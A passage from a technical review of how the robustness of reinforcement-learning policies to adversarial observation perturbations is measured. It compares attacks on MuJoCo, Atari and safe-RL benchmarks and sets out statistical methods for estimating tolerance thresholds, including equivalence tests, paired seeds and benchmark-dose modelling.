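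| Walker2D, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2D, 0.05 | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |
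| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, 0.15 | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

If a 20% loss of return is acceptable, the SA-PPO policy for Walker2D tolerates perturbations of 0.05 under random noise, MAD and Robust Sarsa. At the same size, the learned adversary reduces its return by 35% and PA-AD reduces it by 77%, so the policy's tolerance threshold is below 0.05. A tester in 2020, with only the first three attacks, would not have detected that the threshold was this low.

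Under random noise, the ordinary policies lost 34% of their return on Hopper, 33% on Walker2D, 23% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant. Ant has by far the most readings, so by the square-root argument, random noise should understate the danger most there. These results support the argument only weakly, because the four robots differ in many other ways. Another ordinary Walker2D policy, in the 2020 study, lost just 3% to random noise at the same budget, so results also vary between policies trained in much the same way.

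On Ant and HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack typically made robots with the ordinary policy stop, which left a small positive return. The learned adversary made them run backwards.

PA-AD gave the lowest return in 11 of the 12 rows, and the learned adversary gave the lowest in the other, ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah. The order of the other attacks varies. For example, Robust Sarsa did more damage to ATLA-PPO on Walker2D than the later learned adversary did. The lowest return in each row is therefore the best estimate of the worst case.

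PA-AD also showed that published robustness figures were too high. The learned-adversary study had tested ATLA-PPO with six kinds of attack, and the lowest return on Ant was 3,765. PA-AD reduced the same policy's return to 220 at the same perturbation budget.

#### Atari games

Sun and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on ordinary DQN policies, using 1,000 episodes per result. The FGSM column shows the results of Huang and colleagues' attack on the policy's top-ranked action.

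| Game | Budget | Clean | Random | FGSM | MAD | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 130 | 202 | 0 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 95 | 94 | 19 |

The learned adversary barely did better than random noise, although its optimal solution would be the worst-case attack. It trained for as many steps as PA-AD but had to choose far more numbers. A tester who relied on it would conclude that the Pong policy tolerates a budget of 0.0002, but PA-AD makes the policy lose every point at that budget.

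The learned adversary can also do poorly when the input is small. In MountainCar, where the input has only two readings, it lowered the victim's return to −128, while PA-AD lowered it to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200. Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the task's sparse rewards, which give an adversary little to learn from.

### Policies trained to resist attacks

Robust training can raise the real threshold or only the apparent one. The next table shows a RoadRunner DQN that its designers trained with RADIAL and described as fairly robust up to 3/255. Sun and colleagues attacked it at two budgets, using 30 gradient steps for each aimed attack. The DQN's average score without an attack was 39,102.

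| Attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 41,584 | 23,766 |
| Suppress the best move | 41,824 | 9,808 |
| Suppress the best move, with momentum | 42,330 | 35,598 |
| Force the move with the lowest Q-value | 40,572 | 39,866 |
| MAD | 42,014 | 18,994 |
| PA-AD | 38,214 | 1,366 |

Under the attack designed to minimize the Q-value, the curve is flat up to 3/255. Under PA-AD, it is roughly flat up to 1/255 and then drops steeply, with a loss of 97% at 3/255. Both curves are for the same policy, so the difference in apparent threshold comes from the attack.

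A policy trained against one attack can look especially robust when tested with that attack. Sun and colleagues trained an A2C policy for the Atari game BankHeist on examples of the attack that suppresses the best move. At a perturbation size of 1/255, that attack lowered the policy's score by 2%, from 948 to 927, while PA-AD lowered it to 704.

The PA-AD paper's own training method, a version of ATLA that uses PA-AD as the training opponent, has the same limitation. On Hopper, the resulting policy's return fell from 3,449 without an attack to 2,521 under PA-AD, and to 1,529 under the older learned adversary. Tests of a robustly trained policy should therefore include strong attacks that were not used in its training.

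Kos and Song saw a hint of this problem in 2017. After retraining on FGSM noise, their Pong policy withstood FGSM even at larger budgets than those used in retraining. They also mapped which move the policy chose as they perturbed a single game image along two directions. The map was split into many patches of different moves, and retraining seemed to fragment it further. They warned that the policy might still be vulnerable to other attacks.

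### Thousands of attackers

A strong method can fail because of its settings, such as the adversary's learning rate. Sun and colleagues trained the learned adversary against the ordinary Walker2D policy with 216 combinations of settings. Only one reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the clean return of 4,472.

A tester who tried 50 of those 216 combinations at random would have a 23% chance of finding the successful one. PA-AD depended less on the choice of settings. About a fifth of its settings lowered the return to below 2,000, so a tester who tried ten at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them.

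In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a much larger search. They trained 2,328 attackers against each policy they reported: 1,296 with PA-AD, 600 with the learned adversary and 432 with Robust Sarsa. They ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. They tested 24 policies, from eight training methods on each of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D.

Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three methods, produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 policies, the learned adversary for 8, and PA-AD for 3. Robust Sarsa led even though Andam and colleagues had already discarded policies that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. Tuning may explain part of the difference from the 2021 results, where the Robust Sarsa figures were the best of only 30 attempts. The policies were also different, and many of the gaps between the methods are small.

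A result is more credible when unrelated attacks agree. One Walker2D policy, trained with WocaR-RL and the penalty from SA-PPO, had a return of 4,800 without an attack. Its lowest returns under three attack methods were 4,444, 4,470 and 4,466. Because the methods work differently, it would be a coincidence if all three had missed a much worse attack by the same amount.

By contrast, a Walker2D policy trained with RaC-Mono, the paper's own method for trying to keep the worst-case return from falling during training, had lowest returns of 2,667, 3,108 and 1,603 in three searches. The first two searches missed the worst case, since the third found a lower return, and the third may have missed it too.

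For each training method and robot, Andam and colleagues reported these figures for the candidate policy that did best under attack, so another policy trained the same way may be less robust.

The search took about 1,382 CPU-hours for one policy at one budget. Measuring return at ten budgets would take almost 14,000 CPU-hours, or 576 days on a single processor. Experimenters can save time by starting each search from the best adversary found at the next smaller budget. That adversary is also allowed at the larger budget, so starting from it keeps the measured return from rising as the budget grows.

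#### Automated search on world models

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) automated the choice of attack in *WMAttack*, which tested agents that use a world model, such as Dreamer. Their program chooses among up to five attack methods and sets the budget, the number of gradient steps, the number of restarts and other details.

The search begins with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. A language model helps propose new candidates, and the program tests them in short runs. The program then adjusts the search according to how much each candidate lowered the reward, how often it changed the action, how long it took and how much its results varied.

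On 26 Atari games, the attacks it found against DreamerV3 reduced the normalised reward by 1.034 on average, compared with 0.446 for random search and 0.497 for a feedback-driven search adapted from work on language models. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the reductions were 0.682, 0.352 and 0.319, in the same order. The Atari average presumably exceeds 1 because scores can be negative in games such as Pong.

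The results show how much damage a less thorough search can miss, but not how far the threshold moves. The program can choose the perturbation budget, so some of its advantage may come from larger perturbations. It also favors faster attacks, whereas a worst-case test should rank attacks by damage alone. One could measure a return curve by running the whole search separately at each fixed budget.

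No single method was best everywhere. On Atari, the program most often selected a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, and on the Control Suite it mostly selected FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the output.

### Signs that an attack has failed

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out checks for attacks on image classifiers. Most of these checks also apply to policies, with some changes.

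An attack with several gradient steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step. In the LunarLander results from *RoAd-RL*, however, ten-step PGD damaged the DQN policy less than single-step FGSM did. PGD's steps may have been too small to use the full perturbation budget on many inputs, and larger steps might have corrected this.

Alternatively, PGD may have reached a higher loss at each step and still done less damage to the episode, which would mean the loss is a poor measure of harm. Comparing the two attacks' losses on the same observations would test this, since a lower loss for PGD would mean its search is faulty instead.

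Taking more steps should eventually make no difference, which is why Liu and colleagues stopped at 25. In *ADVLA*, four steps were too few, since two more did further damage at the same budget. For a learned adversary, the equivalent check is to train for longer and with several random seeds until the victim's return stops falling.

An aimed attack should do at least as much damage as random noise. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* also tested an older attack that follows the gradients of a critic, a network that estimates future reward. This attack left the ordinary policies with returns of 3,424 on Walker2D and 5,761 on HalfCheetah, while random noise lowered them to 3,007 and 5,486. A flat curve under the critic attack would therefore have been very weak evidence that small perturbations leave either policy unchanged. In the RoadRunner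 results at 3/255, two of the aimed attacks also did less damage than random noise.

On HalfCheetah, MAD, an attack that uses the policy's gradients, lowered the ordinary policy's return to 1,836. A black-box attack called Snooping lowered it further, to 1,637, even though an attack with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without it. The worst-case return was therefore at least 199 points below the one MAD found.

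An attack should succeed once its budget covers the whole range of an image, because the adversary can then replace every frame with a blank one. The worst-case return can't exceed what the policy earns on blank frames, and it may be lower, since the adversary can also show misleading images. If the measured return is higher than that, the attack is broken. If the policy earns its full return on blank frames, it doesn't use its input, which may be the case for PPO on Highway.

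An attack can pass all these checks and still miss the worst case, so the strongest evidence for a threshold comes from a certificate. In BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues certified that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would change more than 98% of their robust DQN's actions. Sun and colleagues then tested that policy with random noise and five adversarial attacks at the same budget. Its average score stayed between 1,233 and 1,237, compared with 1,237 without an attack.

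## How metric, budget grid and sample size decide the finding

Even with a strong attack, an experimenter has to choose what to measure, which budgets to test and how many episodes to run. These choices can change the reported threshold by a factor of ten or more for the same policy.

### One data set, several thresholds

In a hypothetical example, a policy plays a game with discrete actions. A successful episode earns 1,000 points and a failed one earns 200. An experimenter runs 1,000 episodes at each perturbation budget, always with the same attack.

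| Budget | Changed actions | Failure rate | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.002 | 1% | 0% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.005 | 3% | 0.5% | 996 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 3% | 976 | 520 |
| 0.02 | 15% | 10% | 920 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 40% | 680 | 200 |

The last column averages the 50 lowest returns at each budget. At a budget of 0.005, five of the 1,000 episodes fail. They lower the overall mean by only 4 points, but they lower the average of the worst 50 episodes by 80 because they make up a tenth of them.

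The threshold depends on which column the experimenter uses:

| Measure | Rule for "no change" | Largest tested budget that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | None | 0.001 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | Falls by at most 50 points | 0.002 |
| Failure rate | At most 1% | 0.005 |
| Mean return | Falls by at most 50 points | 0.01 |
| Percentage change, with a bonus of 1,000 points per episode | Falls by at most 5% | 0.02 |

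The last row shows a weakness of measuring loss as a percentage of clean return. A fixed bonus at the start of every episode doubles the clean return to 2,000 without changing how the policy plays. The loss of 80 points at a budget of 0.02 is then 4% instead of 8%, so the budget passes.

Subtracting a fixed 990 points from every episode's return has the opposite effect. The clean return is then 10, so the same loss of 80 points becomes a change of −800%, and the threshold for a 5% loss drops to 0.002. The same problem occurs in real benchmarks. Mohan and colleagues divide by the clean result, and their near-random PPO policy for LunarLander scores as low as −16.7 with one of the defences. *ARB4WM* avoids the problem by dividing by a fixed maximum, but an agent with a clean score of 859 out of 1,000 then can't score above about 0.86 unless an attack helps it.

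#### The area under the curve

The normalised area for the invented policy is 0.868. At least two very different policies would have the same area:

- One drops to about 867 points at a budget of 0.001 and stays there.
- The other keeps all 1,000 points up to 0.02, then falls to 560 at 0.05.

With a margin of 5%, the tolerance threshold is below 0.001 for one policy and at least 0.02 for the other. The area therefore can't show where a threshold lies, or whether there is one. It also gives little weight to small budgets, since the range from 0 to 0.005 is only a tenth of the horizontal axis and the gap between the last two budgets is 60%. Stopping the experiment at 0.01 would have given a score of 0.992.

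### High reward and failed safety

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second total, the safety cost, below a limit. A car might earn reward for speed and add to its safety cost whenever it exceeds the speed limit. As the MetaDrive and DroneRun results showed, the return can stay flat or rise even when the policy commits safety violations.

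Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, built an attack that tries to raise a policy's reward. The best safe policy already earns the most reward possible within the safety limit, so an attack that makes it earn more must also make it break that limit.

At each step, the maximum reward attack searches within the budget for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the highest reward, as estimated by a Q-function. The maximum cost attack does the same with a Q-function for the safety cost.

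The experiments cover two tasks, each with a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. In Run, the robot earns reward for speed but must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the safe area. Each task has five policies, trained with a safe version of PPO and run for 50 episodes each. The table gives the averages under the maximum reward attack, with budgets measured in the l-infinity norm.

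| Task | Budget | Clean reward | Attacked reward | Clean cost | Attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 | 359 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 80.6 |

Under this attack, reward rose on four of the six tasks, so a test that checked only for lost reward would have found nothing wrong on those four. Reward fell by 34% on Car-Circle and 83% on Drone-Circle, which anyone monitoring it would notice.

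Each measure also has its own worst attack. MAD reduced the reward well but did little to raise the safety cost, and on Car-Circle it raised the cost less than random noise did. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that a robot that earns less reward may also stay away from dangerous states. A tester who measures safety cost under the strongest attack on return may therefore set the safety threshold much too high.

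On Ant-Run, policies trained with the SA-PPO penalty, which is meant to keep actions steady, kept their reward under the maximum reward attack, but their cost rose from 0.7 to 122.7. Training against the maximum cost attack worked better. On Car-Run, it held the cost to 0.02 or less under both attacks, though the reward without an attack was 506 instead of 561.

The theory gives a reason to expect very low safety thresholds. When exceeding the cost limit would earn more reward, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, so any attack that raises the cost at all pushes the policy over it. A designer can create a positive threshold by training the policy to a stricter limit than the task requires.

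#### Several policies at once

Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to teams, where unattacked policies may compensate for attacked ones. To attack a team, they first choose harmful target actions, assuming the rest of the team will limit the damage as well as it can. They then search for perturbations that produce those actions.

One experiment tested teams of six policies on a simulated robot-hand task at a budget of 0.06. With three of the six under attack, the cost for a team trained with MAPPO-Lag, a safe multi-agent form of PPO, rose from 0 to 21.4, while its reward rose from 618.7 to 626.6. Under random noise and MAD, the same team's cost stayed at 0. A tester who used only those two attacks would have concluded that a budget of 0.06 was safe.

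The single-agent maximum cost attack raised the cost to 18.6. Both attacks appear far worse than random noise, but it's less certain which of the two is stronger, because both costs had standard deviations above 9.

### What the budget grid can hide

An experiment can only show that a threshold lies between two of the budgets tested. In the invented game, the mean return crosses the 50-point margin somewhere between 0.01 and 0.02. An experimenter who tests only 0.02 and 0.05 sees a clear loss at both and may conclude that there is no threshold. One who tests only 0.001 and 0.05 knows that the threshold lies between them, but the larger budget is 50 times the smaller.

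A logarithmic grid, in which each budget is a fixed multiple of the one before, covers a wide range with few tests. With ten budgets from 0.0001 to 0.1, that multiple is about 2.15. If the threshold lies between two of them, one more test midway on the log scale narrows the range to a factor of 1.47, and a second narrows it to 1.21. Ten evenly spaced budgets up to 0.1 would start at 0.01, leaving everything below that untested.

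Plotting the results on a logarithmic budget axis can suggest a threshold where there is none, though. Suppose the loss is exactly proportional to the budget and reaches 100% at 0.1. It is then 0.1% at 0.0001, 1% at 0.001 and 10% at 0.01. On the logarithmic axis this looks like a long flat stretch followed by a collapse, although on an ordinary axis it is a straight line.

#### Averages of sharp drops

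Averaging sharp drops at different budgets can produce a smooth decline, as in the earlier example of five robots. The spread of the returns can show whether a smooth decline comes from this averaging.

Suppose a training method produces 20 policies, and each earns 1,000 points up to its own threshold and 200 points beyond it. At the perturbation size where the average is 600, half of the policies have dropped to 200 points, and the standard deviation is 400. If every policy had instead declined gradually to about 600, the standard deviation would be near zero. The standard deviation therefore helps distinguish the two cases, but it is safer to measure and report each policy's threshold.

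### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

A p-value above 0.05 in a comparison of attacked and clean episodes can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the experiment was too small or too variable to detect one. An experimenter may instead report that the noise had no effect, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature.

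Suppose a robot's average return without noise is 4,000, the standard deviation between episodes is 800, and the experimenter runs 50 episodes with noise and 50 without. The standard error of the difference in average return is 800 × √(2/50) = 160. If the noise lowers the average return by 300, or 7.5%, a two-sided test at the 5% level will fail to detect the drop slightly more than half the time.

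More data can't prove that the effect is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical procedure can, but that a test can show a difference is too small to matter.

#### Equivalence testing

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as a margin δ, rather than zero, and the test shows equivalence only if the data reject it. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one of which must reject a loss of δ or more and the other a gain of δ or more.

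*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that an equivalence test with margin δ at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The experimenter has to fix δ before the experiment, because anyone who has seen the data can choose a margin wide enough to pass the test.

The same issue arises when engineers compress a language model and call the result "near-lossless". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) requires an equivalence margin declared in advance, and its registered plan rules out treating a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

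If the true difference is zero, the number of episodes needed in each arm (with noise and without) is about

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between episodes. The 1.645 sets the 5% error level. The 1.282 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of showing equivalence when it is true, because it leaves each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. With σ = 800 and δ = 150, n is about 490.

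With 50 episodes per arm, the 90% interval extends about 263 points either side of the observed difference. This is too wide to fit inside a margin of 150 points, so the experiment could not show equivalence even if the observed difference were zero. The same is true for any sample size up to about 150 episodes per arm.

| What the test has to show (σ = 800, 80% power) | Episodes per arm |
|---|---|
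| No loss of 150 or more, ignoring gains | 350 |
| Difference below 150, when the true difference is 0 | 490 |
| Difference below 150, when the true loss is 75 | 1,400 |
| Difference below 75, when the true difference is 0 | 1,950 |

The required sample size rises steeply as the true loss approaches the margin. Budgets just below a tolerance threshold are therefore the hardest to certify, so these tests tend to underestimate the threshold.

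In the 2020 Walker2D test, for example, the 3% loss under MAD is about 150 points, and its 90% interval runs from a gain of about 20 points to a loss of about 320. The loss is not statistically significant, but the data also don't rule out a loss of 5% (231 points) or more. The interval is approximate because the formula assumes that the averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which a few falls can distort.

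Estimating failure rates also takes large samples. If no robot falls in 50 episodes, the true fall rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 episodes without a fall.

### Pairing episodes

Experimenters can run fewer episodes by using the same random seeds in both arms, so that each attacked episode starts from the same pose as a clean one and differences in luck partly cancel. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that, when both arms have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two results from the same seed. At ρ = 0.9, experimenters need about 50 episodes per arm instead of the 490.

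Sharma tested this on a simulated economy, comparing learned tax policies with and without a universal basic income over 22 shared seeds. Most correlations were above 0.9. The estimated effect on wealth inequality (Gini coefficient) was −0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Ignoring the pairing widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so that analysis would have missed the effect.

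Pairing doesn't help if ρ is zero, and it hurts if ρ is negative. In a chaotic task, the attacked robot soon leaves the clean trajectory, so a shared starting pose may have little effect on the final return. A short pilot run with shared seeds will show whether ρ is large enough to help.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, compares methods with a paired sign-flip test. If two methods perform alike, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs at random many times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. It doesn't assume the differences are normally distributed, but in this form it can only provide evidence of a difference and can't establish equivalence.

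### One policy or a training method?

Running thousands of episodes can establish how one trained policy responds to noise. Supporting a claim about PPO or SAC in general requires testing many policies, because training with a different random seed can produce a very different policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) showed that random seeds alone can make one algorithm look like two. It split ten TRPO runs on HalfCheetah, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five and found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016. If one group had been trained with a robustness penalty that had no effect, an experimenter would have credited the penalty with that difference.

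Extra episodes can't fix this. With k policies and m episodes for each,

variance of the average = (variance between policies)/k + (variance between episodes)/(k × m)

If the standard deviation is 600 between policies and 800 between episodes, testing five policies for 100 episodes each gives a standard error of 271. Increasing this to 10,000 episodes each lowers the standard error only to 268. Testing fifty policies for ten episodes each lowers it to 92 with the same total of 500 test episodes, but requires ten times as much training.

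*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds from the acceptable error rates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does the calculation for reinforcement learning that fine-tunes already trained models. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points, it takes 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point difference, 44 to detect a 3-point difference and 99 to detect a 2-point difference.

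*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. Its 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to give similar results. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% with 20 seeds, because training sometimes failed altogether.

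*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores are often skewed and recommends bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results instead of assuming a bell curve. It also warns about multiple comparisons. If noise has no effect and an experimenter runs independent significance tests at ten budgets, each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false positive, which would look like a threshold.

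### What toxicologists learned

Toxicologists have faced the same problem for decades, with doses instead of perturbation budgets. They traditionally looked for the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant harm. The next tested dose, where the study first detects harm, corresponds to the apparent threshold.

The European Food Safety Authority warns in *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) that the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) isn't necessarily a dose without effects. Less sensitive studies tend to produce higher NOAELs, and across many studies the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages about 5% for continuous measurements and close to 10% for yes-or-no outcomes.

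*Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT), points out that this rewards bad design, because a company that uses fewer animals is likely to get a higher "safe" dose. Similarly, an experimenter who runs fewer episodes will tend to report that a policy is more robust.

The criterion matters as much as the sample. In an example from EFSA (2017), assessors could derive no-observed-adverse-effect levels between 25 and 300 mg/kg from the same kidney measurements, depending on whether they used statistical significance, an effect below 10%, the scatter of the controls or the overall trend.

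EFSA prefers the benchmark dose to the NOAEL. Assessors choose a small change in advance, such as 5%, fit curves to the data from all doses, and find the dose that produces that change on the fitted curve. They normally use the lower end of that dose's 90% interval as the starting point for safety limits. A poor study has a wide interval and therefore usually gets a lower limit, so this method, unlike the NOAEL, gives an incentive to run better studies. The benchmark dose can also fall between tested doses, whereas a NOAEL has to be one of them.

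The benchmark dose corresponds closely to the tolerance threshold, but EFSA's standard models need changes before they suit returns. For continuous data, they assume that the distribution is symmetric or right-skewed and that its type doesn't change with dose. Falls make returns left-skewed and become more common as the budget grows. Bootstrapping whole episodes, or whole policies for a claim about a training method, avoids these assumptions. The models also assume a smooth curve, so they may make a sudden collapse look gradual. A policy has a different dose–response curve for every attack, whereas a chemical has only one in a given test.

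### Breakpoint regression

Breakpoint regression looks for a sharp threshold directly. It fits a flat line that turns into a slope:

return = a, if ε ≤ τ
return = a − b × (ε − τ), if ε > τ

A program tries many values of the breakpoint τ, fits the clean level a and the slope b for each, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

The method gives a breakpoint even for a curve that has none. For example, a loss of 25ε² grows smoothly from zero. If an experimenter holds a at the clean return and fits the model to closely spaced budgets from 0 to 0.1, the best breakpoint is 0.029, and the fit explains 98% of the variation. With budgets from 0 to 0.2, the best breakpoint is 0.058. For this loss, it is always at 29% of the tested range, so it depends on the range the experimenter chose, not on the policy.

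Repeating the fit on a shorter range of perturbation sizes is a useful check, because a real breakpoint inside that range stays roughly where it was. The experimenter should also compare the model with a smooth curve on held-out data. Ordinary significance tests don't work for the breakpoint τ, because τ has no meaning when the slope b is zero. If the return drops in a single jump, a model with a slope has the wrong shape.

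### Testing a threshold claim

A test that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. State whether the claim concerns one policy or a training method, which signal the adversary alters, and the norm and units of the budget.
2. Before collecting data, fix a margin for every measure that matters. For a walking robot, these might be a 5% loss of mean return, a fall rate of 1% and a limit on safety cost. Record the share of changed actions as well, to separate an exact threshold from a tolerance threshold.
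3. Use a logarithmic grid that starts well below the real sensor's error and ends where the policy collapses. Then add budgets between the last pass and the first failure.
4. At each budget, tune several different attacks, with at least one aimed at each measure. Pick the strongest for each measure, then run it again on new episodes.
5. Estimate the standard deviations and the correlation between paired episodes from a pilot run, and calculate the sample size from them. Use the same seeds with and without noise. For a claim about a training method, train many policies and find each one's threshold.
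6. Starting from the smallest budget, test whether the loss is below the margin, and stop at the first budget that fails. This order needs no correction for multiple budgets. A claim that requires every measure to pass needs no correction for the number of measures either.
7. Report an interval for the threshold. Its lower end is the largest budget that passed, and its upper end is the smallest budget at which the loss clearly exceeds the margin.

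In the invented game, a loss of 50 points in mean return corresponds to a failure rate of 6.25%. With 1,000 episodes per budget, the failure rate is measurably below 6.25% at a budget of 0.01 and above it at 0.02, so the threshold lies between those budgets. With 100 episodes and the same observed failure rates, the true rate could be as high as 7.6% at 0.01, where there are three failures, and as low as 5.5% at 0.02, where there are ten. Both ranges include 6.25%, so the threshold can only be placed between 0.005 and 0.05. The lower end of the interval holds only for the attacks the experimenter tried, as in any test based on attacks.
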